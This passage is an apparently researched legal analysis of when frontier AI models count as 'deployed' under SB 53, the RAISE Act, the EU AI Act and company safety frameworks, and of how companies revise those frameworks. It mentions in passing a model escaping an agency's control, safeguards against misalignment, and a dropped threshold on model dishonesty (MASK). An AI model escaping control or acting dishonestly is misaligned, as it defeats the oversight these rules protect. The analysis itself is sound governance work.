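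By 27 June, the government had cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026). ENISA was still waiting on 1 July, when the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation to the agency "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). CEPS had listed ENISA among the organisations with access in mid-June, but the agency may have had only an invitation it could not yet use. ENISA had access by 10 September, a delay that Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts at three months.

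Under California's SB 53, Anthropic had deployed the model as soon as one American partner could use it for its own work, wherever its other partners were.

Withholding a model from the EU normally keeps it off the Union market, if the developer clearly excludes Europe and the model doesn't arrive inside another company's product. Mythos Preview was probably off the Union market in April for this reason. Mythos 5 probably wasn't, because it is the same model as Fable 5. If Europeans could buy Fable 5 on 9 June, as a general release implies, Anthropic placed the underlying model on the Union market that day. Taking it offline three days later didn't reverse that. Withholding the less filtered version afterwards limited who could use the model, but Anthropic remained its provider in the EU.

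This gave the Commission more power than its summer negotiations suggest, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, said these powers include access to models for evaluation, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The AI Office therefore had a legal route to examine Mythos 5, at least in principle, though an American export order could still have obstructed it. ENISA had no such route if it wanted the model for its own security work.

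Meta's terms for Llama 4, whose weights it published in April 2025, show how a partial exclusion of the EU can fail. Meta does not license the model to people who live in the EU or companies based there, but it lets Europeans use products that others build on the model. The Commission expects an exclusion to cover such products too, so Meta would remain the model's provider in the EU if a Canadian firm sold a Llama 4 chatbot there.

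### Selected users of Gemini 4 Carbon

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a widely used index of model performance on 28 October 2026, when only selected users had access to it (Artificial Analysis, which compiles the index, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

A benchmarking firm is clearly an evaluator, so its own access wouldn't count as deployment. Whether Google deployed Carbon therefore depends on the other selected users. When Google Cloud offered Mythos Preview in "Private Preview", the recipients were customers with work to do. If Google gave even one customer Carbon to use in its work, and the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, Google deployed it in October and owed a transparency report then. Google didn't deploy it if every selected user was there to find faults. In the EU, at least one selected user would also have to be in the Union,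 which is quite likely given how many European customers Google has.

Google DeepMind may have to review a safety case before an "external launch", but it is debatable whether giving selected users access counts as one. A careful company would say it does, because those users could misuse the model or lose control of it from the first day.

### Free releases labelled experimental

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users of its Gemini app within days. It published a model card about three weeks after the launch. Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had delayed the card because it considered the release experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a voluntary safety pledge with this release.

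SB 53 wasn't in force then. A developer that did the same today with a large enough model would have deployed the model on the first day, because the definition doesn't mention labels or payment. The developer would have only a very weak argument that the public was helping it evaluate the model if millions of people were using the app for homework and emails, with the same access they would have under another label.

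Under the EU AI Act, a free release by a company that hopes to sell the model later is a commercial activity. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, when Google released the model matters more than what it called the release, because a model placed on the market before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

Pistillo cites a model card and a Frontier Safety Framework report that Google has since published for Gemini 3 Pro, which it launched as a preview in November 2025. Publishing these documents for a preview is the better practice, and close to what SB 53 has required since January 2026.

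### Models for defence agencies

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for U.S. national security agencies, in June 2025. If an agency's staff use such a model for their work, the developer has deployed it under both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The developer must publish a report, possibly with redactions. SB 53 makes an exception where this duty strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

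The report might still leave out the most sensitive question, what would happen if the military lawfully used the model in an attack. A developer wouldn't have to assess that, because the definition of "catastrophic risk" in AGORA's copy of SB 53 excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The developer would still have to assess whether the model might escape the agency's control, since that isn't a government activity. Public.Law's text of the RAISE Act has the same exclusion.

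Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that a company supplies, or anyone uses, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Sioli likewise told members of the European Parliament that the Act doesn't cover military uses. But the exemption refers to systems, whereas the duties on systemic risk apply to models.

A developer that sells a defence ministry a complete assistant can argue that the model went to market only inside an exempt system. A developer that supplies only the model weights has a weaker textual argument, though it could say that national security is outside EU law, as the same article recognises. The Commission is unlikely to want to dispute that with a member state. The exemption ends if the supplier also sells the product to hospitals, because the purpose is no longer exclusively military.

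OpenAI's framework counts a sale to a government agency as an external deployment. Anthropic's framework uses the term "publicly deployed", which hardly fits a model that runs on classified networks. Anthropic's duty to publish an analysis therefore probably doesn't apply to such a model unless it falls under another rule.

### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights is the easiest case to classify, since it plainly counts as deployment in California and New York and as placing on the market in the EU. The compute thresholds are harder to apply.

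OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU duties began. According to its model card, training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the chips' peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, that would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Real training runs reach only a fraction of the peak, so the true figure is probably below 10^25.

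OpenAI's model is far below California's threshold, so the same release today wouldn't require a transparency report. In the EU it is a general-purpose model, probably without systemic risk. Because the licence is open, OpenAI should need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

OpenAI's framework called for more than either law. The company fine-tuned a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and released the original weights after concluding that even this version didn't reach its High threshold.

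### The eight cases

"Clear" means that the wording settles the answer, "arguable" means that there are serious arguments on both sides, and "unknown" means that the answer depends on facts that aren't public.

| Release | California and New York | EU AI Act | Company framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers before release | Not deployed: clear | Not placed on the market: arguable | Not a release: clear at OpenAI, arguable at Meta |
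| Claude Mythos Preview | Deployed by 7 April 2026: clear. Deployed weeks earlier: arguable | Not placed on the market in April: arguable | Public deployment at Anthropic: arguable |
| Gemini 4 Carbon for selected users | Unknown: depends on what the users did with it | Unknown: depends on whether any user was in the Union | External launch at Google DeepMind: arguable |
| Paid access for vetted researchers | Deployed: clear | Placed on the market: clear for Mythos 5.2 and for OpenAI's European customers | Covered: clear at Anthropic and OpenAI |
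| Free release labelled experimental | Deployed: clear | Placed on the market: clear | Google waited for general availability in 2025: arguable |
| Model only for a defence agency | Deployed: clear. Full public report: arguable | Exempt: clear for a system, arguable for a bare model | External at OpenAI: clear. Public at Anthropic: arguable |
| Release withheld from the EU | Deployed: clear | Not placed on the market: clear if no version or product reaches the Union, arguable for Mythos 5 | Same duties as elsewhere: clear |
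| Published weights | Deployed: clear | Placed on the market: clear | Public or external deployment: clear |

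## Which definition a developer is held to

A large frontier developer in California or New York is held to two meanings of deployment. The statutory definition determines when it must publish a transparency report. The company's own wording determines when it must keep the commitments in its safety framework, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish that framework. Under the New York State Assembly's text, a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation, as does one that fails to report an incident.

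Both laws also forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. California added this exemption in the same late round of amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly.

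*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that it is still legally unclear what counts as one violation of a framework. Suppose a company promises to test every model before any outsider gets access, then gives twenty banks access to an untested one. If that is one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million in both California and New York. If it is twenty, the maximum is $20 million in California and $58 million in New York, where the penalty for each violation after the first can be up to $3 million.

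### One limited release under three wordings

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to finish testing a model for dangerous abilities "before deployment". Staff start using the model on 1 April, twenty banks get access on 1 June and everyone else on 1 September. The company finishes its tests on 15 June.

| What the framework means by deployment | Tests due | Did the company keep its promise? |
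|---|---|---|
| Any use, including by staff | 1 April | No, it was 75 days late |
| Access for any outsider | 1 June | No, it was 14 days late |
| General release | 1 September | Yes |

The transparency report is due on 1 June under all three wordings, because the banks are third parties. But a narrow wording can leave the report with little in it. A large developer has to summarise the risk assessments it conducted "pursuant to" its framework, and under the third wording the framework didn't require any by June. The company could therefore publish its contact details and the model's intended uses without any test results.

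The Attorney General could reply that both laws require a framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model, and that "deploy" has its statutory meaning in that clause. A framework that covers only general release omits the decision to give the banks access, so it is arguably defective. This is a good argument, but even if it succeeded, the company might only have to describe some kind of review before 1 June, and a brief review might be enough.

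The first wording creates a duty that neither legislature imposed. The state could fine the company for letting its engineers start work on 1 April, before the tests were done.

OpenAI makes a stronger promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under SB 53. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" until OpenAI adds sufficient safeguards. SB 53 contains no such ban and New York repealed one in 2026, but OpenAI still has to obey its own. OpenAI also decides what level of risk is acceptable, so it controls how strict the ban is.

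Because OpenAI doesn't define deployment in that document, a court would have to choose between the statutory definition and OpenAI's broader usage. That choice could determine whether OpenAI breaks the law if it gives engineers a model before running the tests it promises "before deployment".

### Which document binds each company

Anthropic was the first major AI company to say how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In December 2025 it published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, which doesn't use the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

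Anthropic's promises about "publicly deployed" and "internally deployed" models are therefore probably outside the legal duty to comply. The online argument over when Anthropic first "publicly" deployed Mythos Preview was about a word in the voluntary policy, so a fine for breaking its framework was unlikely even if Anthropic was late by its own rule.

The separation might not hold completely. Both states define a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description fairly well. Anthropic can answer that it has named a different document as the framework the law requires. A court would probably agree, since otherwise any safety document a company published could become enforceable. But the ban on misleading statements covers anything a company says about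 managing catastrophic risk, in any document. If a company described a test it had never run, calling the document voluntary wouldn't protect it.

Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework doesn't define deployment or mention internal use, although SB 53 requires the framework itself to cover internal use. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change their safety frameworks, reproduces the compliance framework's list of changes. One of the framework's risk tiers concerns automated AI research, which mostly happens inside the company. Anthropic revised that tier on 24 July 2026 to match a change in its voluntary policy that had taken effect 16 days earlier.

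Promises can also lose detail when they move from the voluntary document to the binding one. The Responsible Scaling Policy included plans for security audits with independent testing by expert attackers until Anthropic dropped them in February 2026. According to Zhu, the only remaining commitment is a sentence in the compliance framework that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The state can enforce that sentence, but it would be harder to break because it is less specific.

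OpenAI similarly uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties in California and Europe and the Preparedness Framework for its own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment, so a lawyer could argue that the appendix is part of the binding framework.

xAI has one document. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) declares that it complies with SB 53. It covers the "development, deployment, and release" of xAI's models, so deployment seems to include something other than release, perhaps use by staff. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which replaced it on 30 June, keeps the same three words. A passage that Zhu quotes from the new version refers to "systemic risk", the EU's term, which suggests that xAI intends the document for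 Europe too.

It is less clear which documents Google and Meta rely on. Zhu's collection includes separate compliance documents for Anthropic and OpenAI but not for Google or Meta. Google and Meta's current frameworks are Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 and the second version of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, both from April 2026. If these are also their SB 53 frameworks, then Google's "large-scale internal deployment" and Meta's definition of internal deployment have legal force in California.

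### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the model was the first OpenAI had placed at its High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment at that threshold, and the Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before deployment.

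OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in GPT-5.3-Codex's safety report that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this model couldn't do. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the framework wasn't ambiguous at all. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

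This dispute was about which models needed the safeguards, and nobody disagreed that OpenAI had deployed the model. But a dispute over "deployment" could go the same way if the company left the word undefined and explained what it meant only at or after release. The exemption for good-faith statements would help a company that had sincerely misread its own framework, but only against a charge of misleading the public. New York's text has no such exemption from the duty to comply with the framework.

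OpenAI introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* three months later. In it, OpenAI commits to tailoring its safeguards to a model's capability and deployment "as appropriate". The framework doesn't repeat the promise that the Midas Project relied on, so a group making the same allegation today would have much weaker grounds.

### Changing the wording

A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but neither state's law defines "material".

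A company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the change, so the public may learn of it after the company has acted on it. A company could narrow its definition of deployment on 1 June, open a model to customers under the new definition on 2 June, and publish the change on 1 July. It isn't settled which version binds the company between 1 June and 1 July. The 30-day allowance suggests that the new version already applies, but the duty to comply with a published framework suggests that the old one still does.

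Zhu calls a change to a single commitment material if it alters the commitment's scope, trigger, strength, consequences, disclosure or the person responsible. By that test, narrowing "deployment" is material because it narrows the scope of every commitment that uses the word. If most of the framework's commitments depend on that definition, a company would have a weak argument that it had edited only one definition and that the statute is about modifications to the framework as a whole.

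Companies don't always announce changes to their frameworks. In March 2025, before SB 53 became law, Meta replaced "internal deployment" with "closed deployment" in its framework's list of release types, without an announcement or a new version number. Zhu judged this immaterial because the list still covered the same releases. But in ordinary English, a closed deployment, unlike an internal one, could include a few chosen customers.

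Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. In the eight revisions that had some public explanation, readers of the explanation could not properly identify 64% of the material changes. For 30% of the material changes, the explanation didn't mention even the general type of change. Across all twelve revisions Zhu traced, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, but other models that coded a sample reached similar results.

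xAI's revision of June 2026 is the most awkward for the 30-day rule. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no public explanation for any of them. In one, xAI replaced a numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, with a general statement about acceptable risk. If those changes add up to a material modification, xAI owed a justification by the end of July.

In its justification, a company only has to explain why it changed its framework. Zhu proposes that companies also list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. OpenAI promises a list of changes with justifications within 30 days, and so does Anthropic for its compliance framework. But Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions of that framework from its website, so readers can't check the list against them. New York's new office may be able to require more by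 rule, because the Assembly's text lets it consider additional publication requirements and ask companies to send it their frameworks.

### Fixed terms and flexible tiers in Europe

In the EU, the AI Act's own terms determine when a company's duties as a model provider begin, so it can't change that by redefining deployment. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes a measure in the Code of Practice that requires safeguards "along the entire model lifecycle", so that requirement doesn't depend on deployment. But another measure in the Code lets each signatory define which attackers its security should withstand.

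Signatories also set their own risk tiers. OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation, such as running influence operations. It expects monitoring after deployment to work better than testing beforehand, so its own definition of deployment still affects when protection against this risk starts.

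The EU's rules on changing a framework are somewhat tighter than California's. According to Zhu, signatories must record how and why they changed their framework and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office can therefore compare versions itself, even if the company's explanation is vague.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Critics of SB 53's design argue that it penalizes companies for making precise commitments. A company can miss the deadline if it promises to finish its tests before any outsider gets access, but it can hardly break a promise to test "as appropriate". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law's minimum requirement was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that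 companies were publishing fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached, but that they had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

Legal minimums may also lead developers to weaken stronger promises. Microsoft used to promise to hold a discussion every six months about improving its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations" (Microsoft's list of changes, quoted in Zhu). California, New York and the EU's Code all require a yearly review.

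Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A company that breaks a promise about something outsiders can't see may therefore never get caught, so it has less reason to make that promise vague. Companies have the most reason to be vague in promises the public can check, and a promise tied to a product's launch date is one of the easiest to check.

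By Zhu's count, weakened, removed or relocated commitments made up 78% of changes to existing promises in framework revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards, so the figures don't show that the law made companies loosen their frameworks. In September 2025, before the governor had signed the law, Google DeepMind removed the figure in its threshold for AI research, which had been a doubling of the pace of progress. A dozen revisions are too few to settle whether the law had an effect, but companies evidently loosen their promises even without a legal reason.

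Supporters of the design answer that rules on such a young technology should follow what developers learn. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues for minimum standards that can adapt as safety practices develop. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, also argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. It has an obvious interest in rules modelled on what it already does, and Zhu's findings suggest that quiet changes are still common. There is also a political argument for the design, since a strict rule protects nobody unless it passes. CSIS found that the states' stricter proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

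Anthropic, itself a developer, now wants less to depend on each company's own wording. In June it proposed that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency that can act on the results (Anthropic, 2026).

The case for flexibility is much stronger for tests and thresholds than for the word "deployment". Researchers are still learning how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it is easy to establish whether a bank has access to the model. A legislature could require every framework to use "deploy" as the law defines it, with a separate term for internal use, and still let each company choose its tests. Companies could still promise more than the law requires, and readers could tell which releases each promise covers.
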